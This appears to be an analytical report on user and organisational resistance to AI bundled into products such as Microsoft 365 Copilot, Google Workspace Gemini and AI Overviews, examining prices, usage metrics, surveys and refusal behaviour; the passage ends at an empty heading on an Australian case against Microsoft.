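# Resistance to bundled AI and the speed of AI deployment

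## What bundled AI is and what resistance could delay

Bundled AI is artificial intelligence that a company adds to a product people already have, and sells or supplies as part of that product. Examples include the assistant in Microsoft Word and the written summaries above Google's search results. Users got these features without seeking them out, and quite a few did not want them. Some switch them off or cancel, many more ignore them, and some schools and employers block them. It is unclear how much this slows the spread of AI. Forecasts of AI's economic effects can leave out a delay of a few months, but a delay of years would have to be included, both in those forecasts and in forecasts of the risks that come with AI in wide use.

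Google's office suite, Workspace, is a clear example of bundling. Until January 2025, a firm that wanted Gemini, Google's AI model, in Gmail and Docs bought it as an add-on. On 15 January, Google (2025) announced that its business and enterprise plans would include it. Bundling in this sense concerns what a product includes and how the customer pays for it.

A *default-on* feature is active unless the user or an administrator switches it off. Microsoft's *Updated UI for Copilot Chat entry point*, a notice to administrators, describes how the company moved the button for Copilot, its AI assistant, from the toolbar into the document. The button stayed on by default, and administrators did not need to take any action.

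A *forced migration* is a move to new software that users must make because the vendor withdraws the old version or stops supporting it. It need not involve AI, but the Workspace announcement included a small one. Google stopped selling the separate Gemini add-ons, so a firm could no longer buy plain Workspace and add Gemini for a few people. Google told existing subscribers to expect an email about their new price.

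### The main bundles, 2024 to 2026

Search has the largest AI bundle by far. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that Gemini models write from web pages and that appear at or near the top of the results (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). Google launched them widely in 2024 and counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users by June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). That figure presumably includes people who always scroll past the summary. AI Overviews reached France only on 22 July 2026, and L'Internaute's *AI Overviews* (2026) advised searchers the same day to disable them. However, Google has no setting that removes AI from search completely, according to Corbett (2026) in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*. Searchers can add "-ai" to each query, or make the plain Web results the default in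 Chrome and lose the news stories, the fact cards and the calculator in the search bar. Website owners have more control. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Lets Websites Opt Out of AI Search Results*, reports that since June 2026 they have been able to keep their pages out of the summaries without hurting their ordinary ranking.

American schools learned in November 2026 that they could not keep Google Search without its AI summaries, a change that *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (Carrillo, 2026) had reported in advance. Google called this "more choice, not less" and promised that the AI would lead students through problems step by step. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes that statement with open disgust. Los Angeles school officials disabled the summaries on school-issued devices anyway, according to *As Google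 threatens to cut schools' search access* (ABC News, 2026).

Messaging apps don't charge for their AI, so the bundling appears in the screen layout rather than the price. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collected 90 examples, over four months from September 2024, of new AI features in 53 products that had previously worked without them. WhatsApp's search bar, which used to find contacts and conversations, now also leads to an assistant from Meta, the app's owner. Snapchat keeps its assistant above every other conversation, and users cannot remove it. The examples came from the researchers' own apps, their friends and an open call on social media, so they are good evidence that companies do these things but not of how often.

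In January 2025, Microsoft added Copilot to the Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. It had 84 million consumer subscribers at the time. Microsoft had piloted the change from October 2024 in Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft 365 Personal and Family Plans Get New Copilot Features*. The US price of the Personal plan rose from $6.99 to $9.99 a month, an increase of 43% according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft 365 sees 43% price hike thanks to Copilot*. The Family plan also became more expensive, but only the subscription's owner gets Copilot.

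Microsoft let subscribers turn Copilot off in the apps, and it let existing subscribers move to "Classic" plans without Copilot "for a limited time". How it told Australians about those plans later became the subject of a court case. If Microsoft withdraws the Classic plans, the people on them will be forced to switch. Existing subscribers paid the higher price only from their next renewal, which Microsoft says fell as late as January 2026 for some annual plans, so cancellations counted in the spring of 2025 reflect only part of the reaction.

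Bundling Gemini into Workspace raised the price for some firms and cut it for others. A firm on the Business Standard plan with the Gemini add-on went from paying $32 per user per month to $14, according to Constellation Research's *Google Workspace drops Gemini add-on charge, raises business, enterprise plan prices* (2025). A firm on the same plan without the add-on went from $12 to $14, and it pays the extra $2 even if it tells its staff not to use Gemini.

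Microsoft raised its prices for business customers on 1 July 2026. It had announced the increases the previous December, and Foley (2025) reported in *Microsoft to increase Office suite prices across the board starting July 2026* that officials attributed them to AI features such as Copilot Chat, the basic version of the assistant, together with security and management tools. The table gives US list prices per user per month. E3 and E5 are Microsoft's suites for large organisations, F1 and F3 are its cheap plans for frontline workers, and the Workspace prices are for annual contracts.

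| Plan | New price from | Before | After | Rise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Personal | January 2025 | $6.99 | $9.99 | 43% | Tom's Hardware |
| Workspace Business Starter | January 2025 | $6 | $7 | 17% | 9to5Google |
| Workspace Business Standard | January 2025 | $12 | $14 | 17% | 9to5Google |
| Workspace Business Plus | January 2025 | $18 | $22 | 22% | 9to5Google |
| Microsoft 365 F1 | July 2026 | $2.25 | $3 | 33% | Foley |
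| Microsoft 365 F3 | July 2026 | $8 | $10 | 25% | Foley |
| Microsoft 365 E3 | July 2026 | $36 | $39 | 8% | Foley |
| Microsoft 365 E5 | July 2026 | $57 | $60 | 5% | Foley |

The same $3 increase is 43% for a home subscriber and 5% for a firm on E5, which is one reason to expect more refusals from home subscribers than from corporate purchasing departments. But AI shouldn't be treated as the reason for the whole increase. Microsoft raised E3 from $32 to $36 in 2022, Foley notes, and cited added features then too.

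### The unbundling of April 2026

The Microsoft bundle has also shrunk. In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) began adding Copilot Chat to a side pane in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote for users without a separate Copilot licence. Half a year later, it removed the pane for some of them.

The withdrawal applied to organisations with more than 2,000 Microsoft 365 seats. A seat is one paid licence for one named user, whether or not that person uses it. Within those organisations, it affected only users without the $30-a-month Copilot licence, according to Berry (2026), in *Major M365 Copilot Changes Coming April 15*. They lost Copilot in the four apps but kept it in Outlook and in the separate Copilot app. Barry reports in *Microsoft Pulls Free Copilot. Here's What Happens Next* that smaller customers kept it in all of these apps, with slower service at busy times and prompts to upgrade.

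Sources differ on when Microsoft removed the button. Drexel University's *Copilot Chat change in Office Apps*, a notice to staff, gives 15 April 2026, the day Microsoft had announced. According to Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat Changes on May 16, 2026* (2026), Microsoft postponed the change one day after it was due, to 16 May. Both can be right if the removal reached customers in stages.

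Microsoft told administrators that it wanted "to ensure a high-quality experience". Golev (2026), in *Microsoft Is Removing Copilot Chat From Office Apps for Its Enterprise Customers*, thinks a drive to sell licences is a more likely explanation, because every request from an unlicensed user uses Microsoft's computing power and brings in almost no extra revenue. Consistent with that explanation, Microsoft then limited unlicensed users' overall use of Copilot Chat, from 2 November 2026 for smaller customers and from 9 November for larger ones. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*, reports that administrators can neither see nor change the limits.

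None of this was resistance. If Copilot use in large firms fell in the spring of 2026, the most likely cause is that Microsoft had removed the button, and anyone carelessly comparing the figures before and after would wrongly blame the users. The timing is also awkward for Microsoft, because large customers lost the assistant in Word in the spring and began paying more in July, with Copilot Chat among the stated reasons.

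### Where the delay comes from

Resistance is anything users, staff or organisations do that slows or prevents deployment, including doing nothing. The delay it causes has several sources, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Refusal is a deliberate decision not to use an available AI feature. It includes adding "-ai" to every search query or switching to a Classic subscription plan, but not overlooking a feature or having no use for it. Usage reports don't distinguish refusal from these other reasons for not using a feature, so refusal is hard to count.

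Switching costs are what a user or organisation must spend or lose to change from one way of working to another. The April withdrawal revealed some of them. In *Removal of Copilot Chat Availability in M365 Apps*, a thread on Microsoft's forum, Beth_P1230 (2026) complained that the change would affect her organisation's training materials. Another customer in the thread, with more than 50,000 unlicensed users affected, listed the training sessions and guides it had already produced and asked what else Microsoft might withdraw. A firm that has written off its training once will think longer before paying for more. People who stop using AI also face switching costs, as Corbett found when the calculator was gone.

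The third source, institutional inertia, comes from an organisation's rules, budgets, liabilities and routines, and can cause delay even when nobody objects. At Drexel, an employee who wants Copilot back in Word files a service request, and the department pays for an annual subscription, which may mean waiting for next year's budget. In an anonymous comment under the Tom's Hardware article, one reader expected to wait years for Copilot because a government agency had approved OpenAI's tools but not Microsoft's.

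These sources overlap, so adding them up overstates the loss. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of workers would refuse AI and 30% work for employers who have not yet approved it. The sum is 50%, but some of the refusers work for those same employers. If the two groups are independent, 56% of workers (0.8 × 0.7) can and will use AI, so the loss is 44%. Refusers at firms without approval add to the loss only once their employers approve AI.

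### What resistance can do to adoption

Resistance can lower the adoption ceiling, the largest share of potential users who will ever adopt. Suppose a vendor adds an AI assistant to the software used by an office of a hundred people. If twenty of them will never use AI for their work, whatever its quality or price, adoption in that office cannot exceed 80 percent.

Suppose instead that all hundred will eventually use it, but half of them wait until the firm has written a policy and a colleague has shown them how. The ceiling stays at a hundred, but the adoption speed, which is the rate at which adoption approaches its ceiling, falls. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts because slow adoption causes a gap that closes with time, unlike the gap left by a lower ceiling.

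The twenty objectors might instead switch the assistant off and open ChatGPT in a browser. Copilot's figures would get worse, but the amount of AI used in the office would not change. Using AI at work without the employer's approval is called shadow AI, and most company statistics miss it. Similarly, students whose school blocks AI on the devices it issues can still use it on their own phones. Microsoft plainly regards other AI products as competition. Microsoft's *Expanding the availability of Copilot* (2026) announced on 1 December that businesses could buy Copilot without a Microsoft 365 subscription, and compared Copilot's cost with that of Claude and ChatGPT. Much of the visible anger at bundles may be about whose AI people use and who chooses it.

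The delay from resistance is the gap between actual deployment and the deployment that would have happened if the same bundles had met no resistance. A comparison with a world without bundles would also include the effect of bundling, which puts AI in front of hundreds of millions of people far sooner than separate sales would have. Adoption can therefore be fast and resistance strong in the same year.

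The estimate of that gap starts with a choice of measure, because the answer depends heavily on whether one counts the people who have an AI feature, the seats that firms pay for or the people who use it. On Golev's figures, firms paid for 15 million Copilot seats in early 2026, against some 450 million business users of Microsoft 365. The next steps are to examine refusal, first among consumers and then inside firms, and the cost of the change to an organisation. Past forced migrations give a check on both, because they left records of how long people held out when the vendor gave them no choice. All of this is needed to draw an adoption curve and read a delay from it. The forecasts of economic impact and of the uses of AI that bear on safety come last because they need that delay as an input.

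## Choosing a measure of deployment

Deployment has four stages. A vendor *supplies* AI to everyone whose software contains it. An employer or subscriber *licenses* it by paying for a particular person to have access. That person *uses* it by giving it something to do, and a person or firm *relies on* it once their work would suffer without it. Each stage usually covers fewer people than the one before, and people can resist at every step. For example, a purchasing department can decline to buy licences, and employees can ignore the ones it buys.

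The data get worse at each stage. Vendors publish how many customers they have, so supply is easy to count. They also know how many licences they have sold, but they tell investors only when they choose to. Evidence on use comes from software logs and surveys of workers. An employer can see its own staff's logs, while the vendor can see everyone's but tends to publish growth rates. Hardly anyone measures reliance directly, so researchers infer it from the number of business functions in which a firm uses AI, or from what it tells investors.

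Bundling makes licence counts a poor measure of deployment. A firm that subscribes to Google Workspace has licensed Gemini for its whole staff, whether or not it wanted to. Licence counts are informative only where the vendor sells the AI separately, as Microsoft does with the full version of Copilot. Even then, they measure employers' willingness to pay rather than workers' resistance, because most office workers without a Copilot seat were never offered one.

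The stage of deployment to measure depends on the forecast. A forecast of a vendor's revenue needs the number of licences, multiplied by the price customers actually pay. A productivity forecast needs use, because an unused licence only adds to costs. Forecasts of job losses need something closer to reliance. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a study of US Census survey responses, found that firms using AI in more of their business functions were more likely to report cutting jobs because of it. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts once the researchers controlled for those functions and the firm's spending. Such cuts were rare, at 2% of firms. Most safety forecasts also need reliance, since an AI agent with access to a company's systems matters more than a chatbot that somebody tried once. Forecasts of exposure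 to security flaws need supply, because a flaw can expose people who never open the assistant.

The best general measure for estimating the delay from resistance is the share of people who use AI for work in a given week. Weekly use comes late enough in the deployment sequence to reflect people's refusal to use AI, and surveys have tracked it for long enough to show a trend. The measure should cover every AI tool a person uses, including shadow AI. Assessing effects on jobs and safety also requires a measure of reliance on AI.

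### From Copilot seats to Copilot users

Microsoft first disclosed its Copilot sales in January 2026. The 15 million paid seats were 3.3% of its 450 million business users, according to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). Paid seats reached 20 million in April and more than 30 million in July, which Foley put at roughly 7% of the base. Sales therefore rose by about half in those three months. UC Today's *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* implies that they doubled, because it dates the 15 million to April. Microsoft gave no new user numbers in October, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) noted that the base had by then reached 470 million.

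The usual estimate is that only 20 to 30% of paid seats are active in a given week. This figure calls for more caution than the seat counts because the outlets that repeat it attribute it to different sources. Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11* (7 July 2026) credits an unnamed industry report. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it*, from the same month, credits "enterprise surveys". IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption*, written after Microsoft's results of 29 July, credits a leaked memo by Jacob Andreou, the executive in charge of Copilot, and describes the memo's figures as previously undisclosed.

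The Information broke the story of that memo, on 2 July according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Merges Enterprise and Consumer Copilot Apps*. Its story led with Andreou's plan to merge the consumer and business apps and cut unwanted features so that Copilot could "earn the right to exist". At least one of the figures IDM calls new, the 4.5% share of paying customers, had already appeared in late June in The Next Web's *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*, and anyone could have worked it out from Microsoft's own announcements. Windows Latest, writing within days of the leak, mentions the memo but takes the weekly share from elsewhere, so that figure more likely came from surveys. If so, it is weaker than one from Microsoft's logs, since none of these outlets explains who answered, when, or what counted as use.

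It also dates from when there were 20 million seats, when it implied 4 to 6 million weekly users. The current number depends on how many holders of the 10 million seats added by July use Copilot. If they use it at the same rate as earlier holders, 6 to 9 million people use paid Copilot in a given week, or 1.3 to 2.0% of 450 million. If none of them has started, the number is still 4 to 6 million, or 0.9 to 1.3%. If all of them use it every week, the number is 14 to 16 million, or 3.1 to 3.6%. The share cannot exceed 6.7%, because only that many have seats.

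Microsoft does not publish how many people rely on Copilot, but daily use is a rough substitute. In a national survey of American workers in November 2025, 35% had used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week and 12% had used it daily (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). About a third of weekly users were daily users, and the last row of the table applies that ratio to Copilot.

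| Stage | What the figure counts | People | Share of base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Business users of Microsoft 365 (an upper limit) | 450 million | 100% |
| Licensed | Paid Copilot seats, July 2026 | 30 million | 6.7% |
| Used | Weekly users, if 20 to 30% of seats are active | 6 to 9 million | 1.3 to 2.0% |
| Relied on | Daily users, if one weekly user in three is one | 2 to 3 million | 0.4 to 0.7% |

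The lower rows leave out everyone who uses the free Copilot Chat. In January, Microsoft told investors that it had "multiples more" Copilot Chat users than paid seats. If that means at least twice as many, there were 30 million or more, several times the number of weekly users in the table. Microsoft did not say how often they used it, and its later restrictions on Copilot Chat may have reduced their number. The share of Microsoft's business users who use some version of Copilot each week is probably well above 2%, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

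### What Microsoft's own figures leave out

Microsoft describes much heavier use of Copilot. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that average weekly engagement with Copilot was "on par with Outlook and Teams". In April, Microsoft had compared it with Outlook alone, according to Analytics Insight's *Microsoft Copilot Reaches 20 Million Paid Seats as Enterprise Adoption Expands*. The company did not define engagement on the July call. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) repeated the comparison a day later, citing only that call.

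Microsoft's claim can be true even if most Copilot seats are idle. Suppose a firm has 100 Copilot seats. All 100 people use Outlook five days a week, and 25 of them also use Copilot five days a week. Engagement is five days for both products when averaged over the people who use each one, but it is five days for Outlook and 1.25 for Copilot when averaged over all seats. If Microsoft averaged over users, its claim leaves out the other 75 people.

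Microsoft also told investors that the time from deployment to "high usage", meaning that more than 80% of a customer's users are active in a month, had fallen from months to days. This figure excludes customers that never pass 80%, and Microsoft did not disclose how many there are. A launch-day training session in which everyone types a prompt would be enough to pass the threshold. Adam Mansfield, a consultant who negotiates with Microsoft for large customers, told The Information that the company had committed tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to training for some buyers of many seats.

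In October, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reported that daily users had risen more than fivefold in a year and nearly 50% in a quarter. Millward lists these growth rates, but Microsoft did not disclose the number of daily users. A fivefold rise could be from half a million to 2.5 million, about 0.5% of the base, or from 4 million to 20 million, over 4%. Some of the growth must also come from new seats, since the number of seats doubled between January and July alone. Still, a fivefold rise suggests that people are not abandoning the product, and it is a good reason to treat the 20 to 30% figure as out of date.

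### How counts of users go wrong

In its reports to administrators, Microsoft counts a licence holder as an active user if they tried at least one Copilot feature in the chosen period. Opening the Copilot pane does not count, but submitting one prompt does. Administrators could choose periods of 7, 30, 90 or 180 days, so a person who typed one question in half a year could appear as active. In July 2026 Microsoft made 28 days the default, according to its *M365 Copilot usage reports* (2026). A few actions count without a prompt. Since December 2025, for example, a licence holder has counted as active after viewing meeting notes that Copilot wrote in Loop, Microsoft's shared-document app.

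The definition has also widened. On 1 July 2025, Microsoft began to include the web version of Copilot Chat when people used it inside Outlook and Teams. Microsoft says the number of people using several Copilot features at least doubled between June 2025 and June 2026. If it based that claim on the same count, some of the growth came from the wider definition.

Figures from one small organisation show how much the threshold matters. ACORD, which sets data standards for the insurance industry, had 93 people with Copilot licences. ACORD's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Usage Update last 30 days* gives an active user rate of 98.9%, because 92 of them used it in a month. But 23 of the 92 used it on five days or fewer, and only 16, or 17% of licence holders, used it on 16 days or more. ACORD's staff are probably keener than most, since an organisation is more likely to publish good figures than bad ones.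 Most of them used Copilot far more often than the 20 to 30% would suggest.

Seat counts can mislead because customers pay different prices. Foley reports that many get 20 to 40% off Copilot's $30 monthly list price, so they pay $18 to $24. Thirty million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year at full price, but $6.5 to $8.6 billion if every customer had a discount in that range. A forecaster who assumes every seat sells for $30 will overestimate both Microsoft's revenue and how much employers value Copilot. Microsoft also sells Copilot in E7, a $99 suite that includes security products and tools for managing agents. Some employers may have bought E7 mainly for those other products, in which case their Copilot seats are as weak a measure of demand for AI as seats in any other bundle.

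Very large orders distort the count too. Accenture's deal covered more than 740,000 seats, and EY deployed E7 to 400,000 employees. Together the two firms account for nearly 4% of the July total, assuming that Microsoft counts all of their seats. Management at each firm made a single decision, which is little evidence of whether the staff wanted an assistant.

Employers who set targets for AI use can also inflate usage figures. An employee whose manager checks for active days can enter one throwaway prompt a day and be logged as a daily user. Nadella told analysts in October that he did not want customers "token-maxxing", meaning consuming as much AI as possible at the expense of results. Microsoft now charges for some Copilot features by consumption, which provides a measure that is more expensive to fake. The number of customers consuming these paid credits grew by more than 75% in the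 third quarter of 2026. However, unsupervised agents also consume credits, so rising consumption does not necessarily mean that more people use AI.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

Copilot's figures cover one vendor, while surveys can cover every tool, including shadow AI. But survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. From September 2023 to October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share that answered yes rose from about 10% to 17%. A reader unaware of the change could mistake this for a sudden 70% rise in AI adoption.

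The old question asked only about production, so it missed the most common uses of AI. Among firms in the European Union that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales and only about 21% for production, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The share of European firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it for production. The paper applied this relationship to the 7% of American firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025, and estimated that 34% used AI for some purpose. The same method gave an estimate of 45% for October 2025.

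The figure under the new question was 17%, so the wording about production explains only part of the gap. The economists found that excluding very small firms, which the European survey leaves out, made little difference. They think a more likely reason is that the European survey lists eight specific technologies, such as speech and image recognition, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. A manager who would not think of a transcription tool as AI might still tick it on a list. The American figure stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

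Survey results depend as much on who answers and how researchers weight the answers as on the wording of the questions. Allen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, compared three surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms had adopted AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and a survey of executives implied that 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted AI. He attributes much of the difference to firm size. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they adopt AI more often. The executives' survey weights each firm by its number of employees, while the headline Census figure counts every firm equally.

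Weighting explains only part of the gap, though. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census responses by employment, the figure rose from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78%. The rest must come from other differences, such as the wording, the kinds of firm that respond and the people who answer for them. Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use. The Census survey has a weakness too, since only about 10% of the firms approached for the detailed AI questions responded, according to Bonney and colleagues' poster, although that still produced around 117,000 responses.

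These surveys fit the four stages fairly well. Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work, so it measures supply. The 41% measures use, but the weekly figure of 35% from the same survey is better for most forecasts. Firm surveys can miss AI use that workers start themselves. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms, including some that had not adopted it. Among firms that had adopted it, 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

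### Measuring reliance in large companies

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure reliance, and covers the large American companies in the S&P 500 index. It uses the annual 10-K reports that companies must file with the US securities regulator, in which the law prohibits materially false statements. The researchers extracted every paragraph that contained a term from a list of AI keywords. They then had a language model, GPT-5-mini, use those paragraphs to score each firm on a five-level rubric for each year from 2016 to 2025.

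| Score | What the filing shows | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current adoption, or AI only as a risk or a rival's tool | Everest |
| 2 | Exploring AI or building the capacity to use it | Best Buy |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes, without stress on financial results | Fiserv |
| 4 | AI in production, with expected savings or revenue | FedEx |
| 5 | AI central to strategy and embedded across the business | Meta |

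In 2025, 11% of the firms scored 5, 10% scored 4 and 18% scored 1. In 2022, only 5% had scored 4 or 5. Technology companies made up about two-thirds of the firms that scored 5 in 2025. Among banks, 85% scored 3 and none scored 5.

The researchers checked the scores by comparing industry averages with two outside sources. The correlation was 0.76 with the Census survey and, in 2025, 0.87 with data from Ramp, a payments company that can see which of its business customers buy AI products. These checks show that the rubric puts industries in about the right order, but not that 11% is the right level, because neither source measures deep integration and Ramp's customers are mostly smaller firms.

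The rubric also depends on what companies choose to disclose. A firm that relies on AI but sees no reason to discuss it with investors will score too low. A firm that describes its plans in financial terms can reach level 4 more easily than one that has the same technology but says less about it, and the ban on false statements does little to prevent selective emphasis. Best Buy scored 2 because of a passage about training employees to help customers with AI products, which is hardly adoption.

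The measure's main limitation for studying bundled AI is deliberate, because Yu and colleagues wanted to measure AI built into business processes and consider a stand-alone assistant insufficient for many of them. A bank could give Copilot to every employee, see most of them use it each week, and still score 3.

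## Estimating how many consumers refuse bundled AI

Weekly usage figures do not show how many of the people who do not use Copilot have refused it. To identify those who refused, a forecaster needs to know what people do when a company adds AI to a product they already pay for. Companies also have a financial reason to make refusing difficult.

### Why sellers bundle

*Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (Adams and Yellen, 1976) is the classic analysis of bundling, and it applies even if some buyers hardly want one of the products. In an invented example, user A would pay up to $100 a year for an office suite and $40 for an AI assistant, while user B would pay up to $130 for the suite but only $5 for the assistant.

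If the vendor sells the products separately, its best price for the suite is $100, which both users pay. Its best price for the assistant is $40, which only A pays, so revenue is $240. A values the bundle at $140 and B values it at $135. If the vendor sells only the bundle and charges $135, both buy it, so revenue rises to $270 and B counts as an AI customer.

The users value the pair almost equally, though they value each product differently, so a seller can charge one price that captures nearly all of what the pair is worth to each of them. Schmalensee (1981), in *Commodity Bundling*, studied buyers whose valuations follow a normal distribution and found that selling only the bundle apparently always leaves buyers worse off than selling the products separately. In the example, B used to pay $100 for a suite worth $130 to B, and loses that $30 gain under the bundle. A gains $5, so people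 who want the assistant can benefit from a bundle, as the firms that already paid for Google's Gemini add-on did.

Adams and Yellen's logic suits most software, which costs almost nothing to supply to one more user. AI costs the vendor money each time somebody uses it. Suppose a regular user of the assistant costs the vendor $35 a year. With separate sales, only A uses it and the vendor keeps $205. With the bundle, the vendor keeps $235 if B ignores the assistant, but only $200 if both A and B use it, which is less than it keeps from separate sales. In this example, the vendor earns most from customers who pay for the AI and don't use it, though vendors also have reasons to want people to use it, such as keeping them away from ChatGPT.

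The example also shows why a vendor might keep quiet about a cheaper plan without AI. Suppose it sells the bundle for $135 and the plain suite for the old price of $100. A still takes the bundle, but B saves $35 by choosing the plain suite. Revenue falls to $235, less than the vendor earned before bundling. The vendor earns more if B never hears of the plain suite.

### Why people keep what they did not choose

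B may also hear of the cheaper plan and do nothing. The best evidence on this kind of inertia comes from a field experiment on search engines, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026). They recruited more than 2,000 people and followed their searches for two weeks, according to Tech Brew (2025). To identify each browser's search engine, they had participants type "potato" into the address bar and report where it took them.

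The researchers asked some Google users to choose a search engine, which spared them from having to find the setting. Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, Search Engine Journal reports. They offered other users $10 to use Bing for two weeks. According to MediaPost, 58% switched, and 33% of the switchers stayed with Bing after the payments stopped, or about 19% of everyone who got the offer. Among those who stayed, 64% said Bing was better than they had expected and 59% said they had got used to it.

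For a third group, the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing. Many of them did not change it back, which Allcott and colleagues attribute to inattention. In their model, removing all these frictions would double Bing's market share. In a summary for ProMarket, they write that Google's results are better but that users overestimate the difference.

The default-change result bears most directly on bundled AI. If many people keep a search engine that was chosen for them, many will also keep an assistant that was added to Word, so a low opt-out rate does not show that they wanted it. The payment result suggests that bundling can also create willing users. Someone who would have refused Copilot in January may try it because it is there and be using it by June, so a refusal rate from the first weeks after a launch is probably too high to use in a long-term forecast.

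The 1.1-point figure is harder to apply to AI. Google users had years of experience with Google, and an on-screen question changed few minds. People who started using an AI assistant last month have no such habit, so a similar question about AI could change many more. The search engines were also free, whereas refusing an AI bundle can save money. Regulators increasingly rely on choice screens, although *Competition by Design* (Kandula, 2026) notes that there is little evidence that such measures reshape markets.

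Besides setting the default, vendors can design interfaces that encourage AI use or make refusal harder. In screenshots they collected, Beignon and colleagues found that Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in both side toolbars, in the menu bar, in pop-up hints and whenever the user selected text. Photoshop opened with an invitation to try generative AI and showed a second one to users who closed the first. On X, users needed five steps to stop the company from training AI on their data. The researchers match these designs to known types of deceptive design, including nagging and bad defaults, but do not accuse the designers of intending harm. They also note that people may click on such features out of curiosity or by mistake. A vendor that counts those clicks as use will underestimate how many people refuse.

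### What refusers do

Most people who don't want an AI feature probably ignore it, but researchers can survey them to find out why. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults in the summer of 2025 and found 373 who had not used a chatbot in the past year. Of these, 222 (59.5%) preferred not to use one or saw no use for one. The other 151 (40.5%) did not know about chatbots or lacked the skills to use them.

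Both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability. About 70% of those who lacked knowledge or skills also said that help with understanding and using chatbots might persuade them to use one. Among the deliberate non-users, 31.9% had no interest in ever using one, compared with 12.6% of those who lacked knowledge or skills. A vendor can therefore win over some non-users with a tutorial, but not those with no interest in chatbots.

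These figures cover chatbots, which people have to seek out, not bundled AI. Someone counted as a non-user might read Google's AI summaries every day. The 59.5% also overstates refusal because it includes people who had no need for a chatbot.

Switching off a bundled AI feature takes more effort than ignoring it, and users often have to do it again. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, and 85% of them never used generative AI in their work. One graphic designer had stopped updating Photoshop and kept having to turn off new features in other software. Another artist gave up Adobe's products, fearing that Adobe would train AI on clients' work. Others sought clients who disapproved of AI. Some had tried image generators early on and stopped when they learned how the companies had obtained the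 training images.

Working artists have unusually strong reasons to object to AI, since 80% of those surveyed believed they were competing with it. The researchers recruited largely through social media and their own contacts, and they acknowledge that people with strong negative views were more likely to respond. The survey still shows that people use AI they dislike. Although 99% of respondents disliked generative AI, 15% used it at least occasionally, often under pressure from an employer or client. If professional artists can't always avoid AI they dislike, the average Gmail user is unlikely to avoid it more consistently.

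A third response is to downgrade to a plan without AI. Downgrades would be the clearest evidence of refusal, because the vendor's billing system records each one, but Microsoft does not publish how many people moved to its Classic plans. Even that number would be misleading, as the Australian case shows.

People can also leave for a product without AI, and several companies now compete for them. Vivaldi, a small browser company, said in 2025 that it would keep generative AI out of its browser. Mozilla announced in December 2025 that Firefox would become an AI browser, and after many complaints it promised a way to turn all the AI off. Since February 2026, Firefox has had a single switch that blocks its current and future generative AI features. The search engine DuckDuckGo offers a version of its site with the AI turned off. These products all have small market shares, and their user numbers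 are a poor measure of refusal, because many of their users came for privacy long before the AI arrived and because leaving Google or Microsoft means giving up much more than the AI.

Finally, people protest, but it is hard to estimate a refusal rate from protests. In January 2026, DuckDuckGo invited the public to vote for or against AI, and about 90% of the roughly 175,000 votes were against. But people who already distrust large technology companies are more likely to visit DuckDuckGo, and annoyed people are more likely to vote.

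The same problem affects even very large collections of complaints. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find 575,000 posts about harms from AI among 5.7 million Reddit posts. These figures don't show that a tenth of users are complaining, because the researchers had picked the 1,000 forums with the highest proportions of such posts, and 30% of the flagged posts they checked by hand were not about AI harms. They warn that Reddit overrepresents young, male, American and highly educated people, and that what people post may not match what they do. Such posts are more useful for learning what people object to than for estimating how many people object.

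### The Australian case against Microsoft

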